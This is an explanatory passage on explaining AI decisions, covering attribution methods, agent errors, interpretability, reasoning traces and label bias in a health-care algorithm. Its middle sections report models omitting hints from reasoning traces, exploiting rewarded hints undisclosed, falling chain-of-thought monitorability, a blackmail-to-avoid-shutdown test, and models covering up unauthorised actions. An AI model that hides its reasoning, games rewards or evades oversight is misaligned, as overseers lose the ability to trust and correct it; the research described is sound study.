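Choosing which output to explain is harder for language models, because they generate text one token at a time and each token is an output. At every step, the model has tens of thousands of alternatives. In an example from *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022), GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attribution methods usually give most of the credit to the last word, "from". That word helps to explain why the next one ends in "-ing", but not why the model produced "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking".

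Their solution is to attribute the difference between two possible tokens. One version erases each input token in turn:

S(xᵢ) = [q(t | x) − q(t | x without xᵢ)] − [q(f | x) − q(f | x without xᵢ)]

- x is the input text, and xᵢ is one of its tokens.
- t is the token the model predicted, and f is the foil.
- q is the model's output for a token, which is higher for likelier tokens.

If erasing "dog" lowered the output for "barking" by 3 and the output for "crying" by 1, "dog" would get a contrastive score of 2. In the actual example, "dog" raises the output for "barking" relative to "crying", and "stop" raises it relative to "walking".

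Yin and Neubig tested whether contrastive explanations help people predict what a model will do. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw sentences with two possible next words and guessed which one GPT-2 had predicted. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 63.1% with ordinary erasure and 64.6% with contrastive erasure. The gain is small, and when GPT-2 was wrong, students using contrastive erasure were right only 52% of the time, barely above chance. Knowing the right contrast seems to make an attribution more relevant without making the model much more predictable.

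Longer answers add another difficulty, because each token the model writes becomes an input to the next one. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, uses the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", but someone checking the translation wants to know that "noir" came from "black". Nguyen distinguishes three questions:

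- What made this token likely, counting both the prompt and the model's own earlier words?
- What in the prompt made this token likely, given those earlier words?
- What in the prompt made the whole answer likely?

Nguyen measured the difference on 120 factual questions with a small open model. When every token could receive credit, 29% of the credit went to the model's own earlier words, 25% went to the question, and most of the rest went to formatting tokens. When only the prompt could receive credit, about half of the five most important prompt tokens changed. The importance ranking of the tokens also depended on whether Nguyen explained a token's probability or its logarithm, although both put the possible next tokens in the same order.

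Suppose someone is investigating why a model's summary contains an invented fact, and an attribution gives most of the credit to the preceding words of the summary. The source document may have shaped those words, or may still have contributed to the invented fact. Nguyen calls it the self-attribution fallacy to conclude that the source had nothing to do with the error. To find out whether it did, the investigator has to restrict the credit to the source.

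Explaining a whole answer avoids this fallacy, but the usual target is the probability of the exact text, which the analyst gets by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" then count as different outputs, although most users would consider them the same answer. The attribution explains the wording along with the content, and a user who cares only about the content can't easily separate the two.

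*GenerationPrograms* (2025) explains each sentence of a long, document-based answer separately. Before answering, the system writes a plan that specifies which source sentences to use and what operations to perform on them. It then carries out the plan, so a reader can trace each finished sentence through every step to its sources. Unlike an attribution calculated afterwards, this trace records how the system assembled the sentence. It does not explain why the system chose those source sentences over others, which readers of a one-sided answer would often want to know.

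None of this explains why a model tends to give one answer more often than another. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) prompts the model 500 times and explains the most frequent response. That is a sensible way to choose one answer. But if a model recommends refusing our applicant in 300 of 500 runs and approving her in the other 200, explaining a typical refusal doesn't show why the model refuses her 60% of the time rather than always or never. To find out, the bank would have to change something in the prompt, such as her age, and count the refusals again.

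### What an agent did

An agent is an AI system that takes actions and uses the results to decide what to do next. Suppose the bank gives our applicant's case to an agent built on a language model. The agent searches a credit register, opens the record of someone else with the same name, and enters a debt of £20,000. It calculates a score of 30 and sends a refusal. As in the earlier example of a wrong file, she owes nothing and should have been approved.

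If someone asks why an agent sent a refusal, the answer that the score was below 50 is correct but nearly useless. Gijsbers discusses a similar case, in which someone sees a colleague fall past a third-floor window and asks why. The reply is that a second earlier he was falling past the fifth floor. Together with the law of gravity, this accounts for what the observer saw, but it hardly makes the event less puzzling. An agent's previous step often explains its next one in the same way.

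The agent refused her rather than approving her because it opened the wrong record; opening the right one would have changed the result. The bank might also ask why the agent didn't check her date of birth. That check never happened, so no token or action in the agent's log corresponds to it, and a method that divides credit among logged items can't explain the omission.

Nguyen's experiments only cover answers of up to sixteen tokens, so the percentages may be very different for an agent that works through many steps. But the choice of what to hold fixed still matters. If an investigator takes the agent's earlier steps as given, everything after the search looks right. The investigator could instead correct the record, then either calculate how likely the original refusal letter would have been or let the agent continue from there. Nguyen points out that scoring the original text and generating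 a new one are different tests. Only letting the agent continue would show whether it would have approved her.

The investigator would also need to repeat the search itself. The bank can attribute this refusal to an unlucky search if the agent opens the wrong record once in fifty attempts, but if it does so thirty times, the bank has to explain why the agent tends to make this mistake. It should probably start by asking whether anyone told the agent to check dates of birth.

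## Explaining what happens inside the model

An agent's log can list every search it ran and every figure it entered without showing how the language model behind it chose those actions. Finding that out requires a process explanation, which describes what the model does between receiving an input and producing an output. This explanation can be as short as the bank's rule or as long as a record of every operation on a chip, and different levels of detail help answer different questions.

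### Levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr, who studied vision, proposed three levels at which we can understand a system that processes information. For the bank's rule, they look like this:

- Computational level: what the system computes, and why. The rule turns income, debt and age into a score, because the bank wants to lend to people who will repay.
- Algorithmic level: how the system represents the information, and what steps it takes. The rule doubles income, then subtracts the debt and the age penalty.
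- Implementation level: what physically carries out the steps. This could be a processor in a data centre or a clerk with a calculator.

The processor and the clerk follow the same algorithm. A table that listed the score for every possible applicant would compute the same thing by a different algorithm.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three things people want when they ask for transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program follows, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the data and hardware. Someone can have any one of these without the others.

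Suppose the bank's programmers calculate age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. A 65-year-old with a December birthday would count as 66 from January and lose three extra points. The error does not appear in the published rule, but someone who studied the code could find it. Cosmologists ran the same model in two standard software packages and similarly found coding errors that their field had not noticed.

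Neither the rule nor the code would reveal that an agent entered a stranger's debt of £20,000, because the mistake happened in one particular run. Creel gives the example of a telescope carried by a balloon, whose data cosmic rays can corrupt by flipping bits even if the program is sound.

| Level | What it can tell the bank | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the score is for | How the software calculates it |
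| Algorithm | How the rule treats any applicant | Whether the software follows the rule |
| Code | How the software carries out the rule | What happened in one applicant's case |
| Run | Which data and hardware produced this score | How the model treats everyone else |

People often know the details of a neural network's computation but not the algorithm it has learned. An engineer who has a small network's weights can trace every neuron's response to an image and predict how the network will classify it. But as Creel notes, the engineer may still not know why the network classified the image correctly, or how much each neuron contributed. Knowing the training algorithm doesn't help much, because it is different from the algorithm the network learned.

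### From activations to an attribution graph

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover such learned procedures. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) follows the philosophy of science in defining a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised so that they produce or maintain some phenomenon. In a language model, the evidence consists of activations, the numbers its internal parts produce as it processes a text. Single neurons, the obvious parts to study, often don't correspond to any one meaningful role.

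*Circuit Tracing*, which researchers at Anthropic (the company that develops the Claude models) published in 2025, sets out a way around this problem:

1. Build a more readable substitute. The researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate parts of the original model. Training pushes it to use only a few of its many units at a time. Researchers call these units "features", but they are parts of a network and not input variables such as income, so "internal features" is a safer name.
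2. Name the internal features. Someone looks at the texts that activate a unit most strongly and notes what they have in common, such as a connection with Texas.
3. Trace their influence on one prompt. The direct influence of one internal feature on another is its activation multiplied by the weight that connects them, so a feature with an activation of 2 and a connecting weight of 3 contributes 6. An attribution graph shows the strongest of these influences as arrows from the prompt to the output.
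4. Intervene. The researchers suppress or replace an internal feature while the original model runs, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude Haiku 3.5 in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one test, they asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed an internal feature for Texas becoming active as an intermediate step toward the answer, "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat this as an example of good practice. The graph was only a hypothesis until the intervention, which could have proved it wrong.

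Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. They found two paths running in parallel. One estimated the answer at around 92, while the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, and calculated that the answer ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

Yet when they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. This justifies the answer by showing that 95 is correct, but it is a poor explanation because the graph showed the model doing something else. The mismatch probably arose because the model learned to describe arithmetic from what people write about it, but had to learn to do arithmetic by getting answers right.

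Another model may add differently. The interpretability company Goodfire reports in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* that Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B has an addition module that works on circular representations of numbers. On a circle of twelve months, for example, adding six to August means going halfway round to February. A circle with ten positions would track last digits, so the two mechanisms may have something in common, but that would need testing.

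### How far to trust a mechanism

An attribution graph describes the substitute network directly and the original model only by inference. A transcoder could match the original's outputs but compute them differently, such as by replacing a two-step inference with several one-step associations. Interventions reduce this risk because researchers measure the effects in the original model. Šekrst and Geld point out that interventions don't remove the risk, since the features researchers manipulate still come from the transcoder. Each graph also takes a lot of human work, which makes the method impractical for checking the billions of answers a popular model produces.

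*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) raises a more general worry. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard analyses detected brain activity related to the people's emotions. The paper describes similar false findings in AI. Feature attribution, sparse autoencoders (networks that, like transcoders, break each activation into a few units) and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, although these networks have learned nothing for the explanations to describe. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each finding against explicit alternatives and reporting its uncertainty. For the Dallas example, a fair test would include replacing other, randomly chosen internal features to check that this doesn't have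 the same effect.

Researchers also disagree about which parts to look for. The number of internal features that a sparse autoencoder finds depends on the experimenter's settings, and one broad feature may split into several narrow ones. Williams and colleagues think this seems like a failure only if one assumes that a network has a single true decomposition. Biologists choose whether to study ecosystems, organs or molecules according to their purpose, without deciding which level is the real one.

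Cammarata is more optimistic about neurons. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the field misread its early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, a heavily studied image model, were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, he finds that 99–100% of them are. If this holds for language models, as he believes, researchers could study the original network instead of a substitute that may not be faithful to it. But he presents this as a working hypothesis, and a neuron that is easy to label may still do something the label misses.

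### Reasoning traces

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace can be part of the process that produces the answer, because the model uses what it has already written as input, much as a person doing long division uses written sums. That makes the trace a more plausible explanation of the process than the model's account of its addition, which came after the answer.

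But a trace can include steps that did not affect the answer and leave out things that did. Šekrst and Geld cite experiments that found the first problem by cutting traces short or adding errors to them. The models often gave the same answer anyway.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether models' reasoning traces omit information that influenced their answers. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Others contained information that a model should not use without disclosing it, such as an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its trace mentioned the hint, and they corrected for switches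 expected by chance.

Claude's reasoning traces mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's did 39% of the time. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The researchers also trained a model in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. It learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the settings its traces mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

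These percentages probably understate how informative traces are on harder tasks. A model can follow a hint in one step without writing anything down, but it may be unable to do a long calculation unless it writes down intermediate results. If a model can score our loan applicant only by writing "80 − 20 − 30", anyone who reads the trace can see much of what produced the score. In practice, traces have been surprisingly useful for overseeing models, especially on complex tasks.

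People who oversee models often care less about faithfulness than about monitorability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A trace could omit a hint and still show that a coding agent intends to delete a failing test.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that this advantage is shrinking. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured two warning signs: how well models reason without writing anything down, and how well they can control what their traces contain. Models that were better at predicting text before any further training were also better at silent reasoning, and some changes to the architecture also improved it. Reinforcement learning (training by reward)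 and training on text from other models could increase control over the trace. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces.

Individual models seem to follow this pattern. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into its trace, and OpenAI found the traces of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Traces are still useful, but these findings mean that a trace is better evidence of what a model considered than of what it didn't, and this difference is likely to grow.

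### Translating internal activity into text

If a model's written reasoning leaves things out, one alternative is to translate its activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two adapted copies of the model they want to explain. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction match:

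Error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

- h is the original activation, a long list of numbers.
- ĥ is the reconstruction.
- ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared distance between them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare this error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing gave an error of 10 and the reconstructions gave 3, the fraction of variance explained would be 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Their systems for three Claude models reach between 0.6 and 0.8.

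The error formula doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the text that precedes each activation, and later penalised the verbaliser for departing too far from that style. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

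Readable descriptions can still be wrong. Šekrst and Geld imagine one that says an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it represents the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to identify the activation from the list of words alone, so the explanation about softening bad news could be false without making the reconstruction worse. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also questions whether good reconstruction is a test of faithfulness.

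Changing the activation provides better evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions at the end of that line suggested it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When this change was strong enough, the model ended its line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

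A second experiment is more convincing, because adding a mouse-related direction might simply make the word "mouse" more likely. The user asked for a random odd number, and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contained code showing that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions of its activations did. When the researchers edited those descriptions to say that even numbers earned a penalty, and changed the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to the activation.

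Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured a belief that influenced the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld accept the influence but don't accept that it came from a belief. The edit may work the same way a new instruction in the prompt would, and the original activation could be a record of the instructions or a tendency towards even numbers. Evidence of influence may be enough for someone who wants to catch a model chasing rewards, but it isn't enough for someone who wants to know what the model believed.

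Other methods can sometimes confirm a description. In another test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to calculate a sum with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that, and an attribution graph supported this. Early versions of the same model sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and the descriptions showed them treating the user as a Russian speaker well before they replied. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

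Descriptions of things that nobody can observe are the hardest to check. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, but it declined. It never raised the possibility of a test in its written reasoning, but according to the descriptions, the scenario felt constructed. Across many transcripts, descriptions like this were more common in tests than in real use, and less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Some internal state clearly tracks the difference. As Šekrst and Geld argue, that state could be a belief about being tested or just a response to artificial-looking prompts, since both would change in the same way.

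The verbaliser also makes things up. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more accurate than specific details, and that claims which recurred over neighbouring words were more likely to be true. They therefore read the descriptions for themes and treat them as hypotheses. But these findings come from claims about the text the model was reading, and may not hold for claims about its reasoning.

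More training won't necessarily reduce false claims. Their rate stayed roughly flat in the Claude systems, and Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reports that unsupported details increased with training on other models, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen then had the system model the whole range of activations that a description would fit, instead of a single best guess. This slowed the growth in unsupported details without losing the gains in usefulness.

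### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to fully understand neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now gives more weight to research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is concentrating on detecting misbehaviour that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

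Part of the reason is that Claude and other systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know why. The work is more urgent because monitorability is declining, and a company that can no longer rely on reasoning traces needs another way to see problems coming. The team has also found it hard to explain a model's mechanisms completely, while translating activations into text is proving feasible. Anthropic already runs monitors that use such tools, although Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

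Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring progress by experiment.

These decisions are about what is useful soon and don't show that a full mechanistic account is impossible. Cammarata thinks the outlook for one is better than the field feared. The two kinds of work that Anthropic's team now emphasises also need different standards of explanation. A monitor can be useful if it flags problems often enough, even when its explanation of them is partly wrong. An investigator who publishes the cause of an incident has to get it right, which is still hard to do without interventions and checks of the training data.

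### Whether only mechanisms give the real reasons

In the addition example, a model that carries the 1 and a model that combines a rough estimate with a last digit could give the same answer to every sum. This suggests that if the real reason for an answer is whatever produced it, we can find that reason only by examining the mechanism, not from a list of inputs and outputs or the model's own account. Creel makes the related point that several leading theories of scientific explanation require knowledge of a system's parts and how they affect one another.

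Behaviour can provide more evidence about mechanisms than this argument implies. A model that gets the last digit of a sum right but misjudges its rough size will be wrong by a multiple of ten, so a pattern of such errors would be evidence for the two paths. Williams and colleagues recommend looking for this kind of behavioural evidence, and they reject the idea that studying behaviour is inferior to studying mechanisms. Researchers also need to observe behaviour to know what a mechanism should explain and to see whether an intervention has worked.

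The larger difficulty is that a complete description of the mechanism may be true and still not tell people what they want to know. Suppose the bank sent our applicant a record of every operation its processor performed on her file. The record would contain everything that produced her score, but she would be no closer to knowing that her age lowered it by thirty points. Creel raises the same problem for long computer programs. Checking every step could take more than a lifetime, and someone who did so might still not understand how the steps combine to produce the result.

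Some real reasons don't depend on the mechanism. If one bank calculates the age penalty by multiplication and another looks it up in a table, the applicant still loses thirty points at both. Her age is a real reason for each refusal, and she doesn't need to know which method the bank used.

The mechanism matters more when two models behave alike in every tested case but might differ in the next one. A model may give odd numbers because the user asked for them or because it expects a reward, and nobody can tell which from its behavior until the two conflict. The bank's rule doesn't have this problem, because one line of arithmetic covers every applicant. Nobody has such a formula for a language model, which is the best reason to keep studying its internal processes.

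## Explaining how the model was built and used

The bank's formula shows how age lowers the applicant's score, but not why the formula has an age penalty. The bank might have trained its model on ten years of decisions by loan officers who tended to turn down people over 55, and the model learned to do the same. Another bank might have ended up with an identical formula by training on repayment records, if its older borrowers did default more often. Both banks would give the applicant a score of 30 with the same attributions, so she can't tell from the formula which of these happened.

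She has good reason to care, because repayment records would be some evidence that lending to older people is risky, whereas past refusals show only how the loan officers used to decide.

To explain the penalty, the bank has to describe a process that took place outside the model. Someone chose the training data, the quantity the model should predict (called the label), the threshold for approval and how the bank would use the score. Tracing the score to training examples might lead an investigator to the old refusals, but it would not show why someone chose refusals as the label.

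### Process and outcome in the UK guidance

*Explaining decisions made with AI* (May 2020) is joint guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Its chapter *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes process-based explanations, which show that an organisation followed good practice in designing and using its system, from outcome-based explanations, which clarify the result of a particular decision. Leslie (2019) had already made a similar distinction between process transparency and outcome transparency in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*.

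The names can be confusing, because the guidance treats the model's internal workings as part of the outcome. An account of how the bank's formula turns income, debt and age into a score is therefore outcome-based. The guidance also sorts explanations into six types, each with a process side and an outcome side. For the bank, they might look like this:

| Type | Process-based | Outcome-based |
|---|---|---|
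| Rationale | How the bank made sure it could explain its model | Why the applicant scored 30, in everyday language |
| Responsibility | Who built the model, who runs it and who is accountable for it | How she can ask for a human review |
| Data | Where the training data came from and who chose it | Which figures the bank used for her, and their sources |
| Fairness | How the bank tested for bias and reduced it | Whether similar but younger applicants got loans |
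| Safety and performance | How the bank measures accuracy and keeps checking it | Whether the system ran reliably in her case, and how uncertain the result is |
| Impact | Which effects on people the bank considered in advance | What the refusal means for her, and what might change it |

The origin of the age penalty belongs in the process explanation, under data and fairness. The guidance tells designers to look for structural biases in how they turn an objective into a label or a proxy (a measurable stand-in for what they care about). Here the bank cares about repayment and has used its officers' refusals as a proxy for failure to repay.

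The bank can only report this if somebody wrote it down. The ICO lists what an organisation should be able to state about its data, including where it came from, how it was collected, who chose it, how staff labelled it and dealt with gaps, and how they divided it between training and testing. Many AI developers publish such records, known as datasheets for data and model cards for models. In the loan example, an auditor would learn more about the age penalty from one line in such a record, "label: loan officer's decision", than from any analysis of the formula.

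The guidance defines a process-based explanation as a demonstration of good governance. This is a weakness here, because a bank that copied its officers' refusals without checking them would reveal poor governance by saying so. This definition requires a justification, meaning good reasons for using the model, which gives the bank a motive to leave out the actual reason for the penalty. An auditor should therefore ask for the original records as well as the bank's summary of them.

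The guidance is good practice, not a statutory code. The ICO has had it under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. In spring 2026, the ICO (2026) consulted on separate draft guidance about automated decision-making. Regulations that took effect on 12 May 2026 require the ICO to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *Automated decision making* (2026), expected the code later that year. In November, the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

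### Why a doctor should rely on a system

Someone who has to act on a model's output may need to know how the model was built even more than the person it describes. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, argue this for doctors. Some researchers want medical AI to explain each diagnosis, while others, such as the ethicist Alex John London, think careful proof of accuracy matters more. Theunissen and Browning think neither is enough. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

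1. A doctor who uses a diagnostic system needs good grounds for relying on it with her own patients.
2. Explanations of single diagnoses don't supply those grounds. Most of them suit engineers better than doctors, and many come from a second model whose reliability is also in question. A clear explanation can even make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive.
3. Accuracy scores don't supply them either, because a system can do well in the laboratory and badly in a clinic.
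4. Explanations and accuracy scores help a doctor only if she already has reason to trust the people who designed and deployed the system.
5. She therefore needs an institutional explanation, which covers what the designers were trying to achieve, how clinicians contributed, why the system should work in her setting, and how someone will keep checking it.

Good evidence supports the point about accuracy. Google built a system that detected diabetic eye disease with about 90% accuracy on good-quality images. In clinics, many images were blurred, dark or off-centre, and the system often couldn't read them, which made extra work for the nurses.

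Theunissen and Browning support the point about trust with an example from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Patients accept a surgical consent form because they already trust medicine, with its long training, certification and peer oversight. If they didn't, the form would not reassure them.

A well-known pneumonia case shows what an institutional explanation can add. Theunissen and Browning describe a neural network that predicted people with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia. Doctors thought this must be wrong, but the prediction was accurate because asthma patients received faster and more intensive treatment. A feature attribution would have shown asthma as the main factor, which might have helped someone notice the pattern but not understand it. The doctors needed to know that the predictions were based on each patient getting the usual care for their condition.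 This also limits how a hospital can use the model, since sending asthma patients home because of their low predicted risk would take away the treatment that made the prediction accurate.

An institutional explanation can also go out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted a tool from the health-software company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible when doctors knew almost nothing about the disease. Eight months later, the virus, the patients and the treatments had changed, and the original reasons for relying on the tool no longer held. Theunissen and Browning conclude that an institutional explanation should include the date of the next audit.

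The main objection is that general reliability doesn't show that a particular result is sound. If a system is right about 95 patients in every 100, all 100 get the same institutional explanation, which can't be used to identify the five mistakes. The ICO concedes that an organisation may be unable to guarantee accuracy "at an individual level". A bank could choose its data and label carefully, audit its model every year, and still refuse our applicant because of a debt she doesn't owe.

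Theunissen and Browning have a partial answer, since an institutional explanation can warn a doctor that a model may be less reliable for certain kinds of patient. If she knows that developers trained a skin-cancer detector mostly on light-skinned people, she has a reason to doubt its result for someone with darker skin. But knowing about the training data would not help her discover that a nurse had uploaded the wrong photograph.

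They also go too far in saying that explanations of single decisions are useful because professionals already consider the system reliable, "not vice-versa". Glenn Rodríguez found the wrong answer in his COMPAS assessment without trusting the company that sold it. People who distrust an institution may gain the most from seeing what it did in their own case.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

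The choice of label had large effects in an algorithm that American health systems use to find patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used.

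The study used records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was at or above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

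At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that if equally sick patients had received equal priority, the Black share of those automatically identified would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The cause was the label. The hospital wanted to know who needed care, but the developer had trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient would cost. Obermeyer and colleagues checked both quantities with the same test, which asks whether:

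E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

- R is the patient's risk score.
- Y is the outcome that the score should predict.
- E is the average of Y among patients with that score.

The two sides were roughly equal when Y was cost. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But the two sides were far apart when Y was health, because Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. A Black patient will therefore tend to be sicker than a White patient with the same predicted cost.

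To test the label's effect directly, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, again without race, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| Label | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
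| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients but changed the models' predictive performance much less. The developer then repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the developer and the researchers replaced the label with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

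Doctors had corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

An explanation of the model alone could easily have missed all this, because race was not among the inputs and the model predicted cost about equally well for both groups. An investigator had to know what the label was and ask whether it measured what the hospital cared about.

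### Social structure as an explanation

Even if the label caused the bias, that doesn't explain why equally sick Black patients cost less. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, argue that a full explanation of the algorithm's results has to include the reason. They call this a socio-structural explanation, one that cites the institutions, policies, norms and distribution of resources around a model.

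They illustrate the idea with an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to award exactly one A, and Mary gets it. "She wrote an original and thoughtful final" is not an adequate explanation, because several students could have done that. Mary got the A because her paper was the best and the grading system allowed only one. Ross (2021), in *What is social structural explanation?*, proposes that such structures can explain outcomes by acting as causal constraints, as the teacher's rule did by limiting how many good papers could earn an A.

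Smart and Kasirzadeh argue that the health-care algorithm discriminated because its developer built it for a health system with longstanding racial inequalities. Black patients had less access to care, so their costs were lower, and the algorithm treated lower costs as lower need. An explanation of the model alone would probably show that cost was an important feature but not why it was a misleading measure of need.

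The label experiments suggest that the choice of label, rather than social structure, explains why one model selected fewer Black patients than another. American society was the same for all three models, yet the Black share of the top group ranged from 14.1% to 26.7%. By Lipton's standard, an explanation must cite a difference between the two cases, and here the labels differed. Changing the label also removed most of the measured bias without any social reform.

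This reply is correct about that comparison, but unequal care still helps explain why predicting cost produced a racial bias here. If Black and White patients with the same illnesses had received the same care, the cost label would probably have done little harm. Knowing about this inequality also gives designers a reason to distrust the cost label.

However, socio-structural explanations need their own evidence. The hospital's records show that Black patients cost less at the same level of illness, but not why. To explain the difference, Obermeyer and colleagues turn to other research on the effects of poverty, distrust and discrimination. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Patients with Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care. Without evidence this specific, "structural racism" could be a true explanation and still give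 a hospital little idea of what to change. Smart and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that these explanations are hard to produce and not always useful.

*From explaining to diagnosing* (Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, 2025) distinguishes bias that the decision system produces, which developers can fix, from inequalities that it reflects, which require action by society. The health-care case involved both. A new label could send more help to Black patients who needed it, but it would not remove the causes of the $1,801 gap in spending, which came from the way people received care.

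The bank could try a similar fix by retraining its model to predict repayment instead of its loan officers' decisions. If the age penalty disappeared, the old label probably caused it. If some of it remained, the bank would have to find out why older borrowers had more trouble repaying. Their incomes may have fallen when they retired, for example. The bank might struggle to answer either question, because its officers turned down so many older applicants that it has few records of how well they repay.

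## How counterfactual explanations are defined and computed

A counterfactual tells a rejected loan applicant what would have got her the loan, which an account of how the bank built its model does not. But the bank has many true counterfactuals to choose from. It would have approved her if she had earned £10,000 more, if she had owed nothing, or if she had been seven years younger. To present one of these as the explanation, the bank needs a way to decide which change is smallest.

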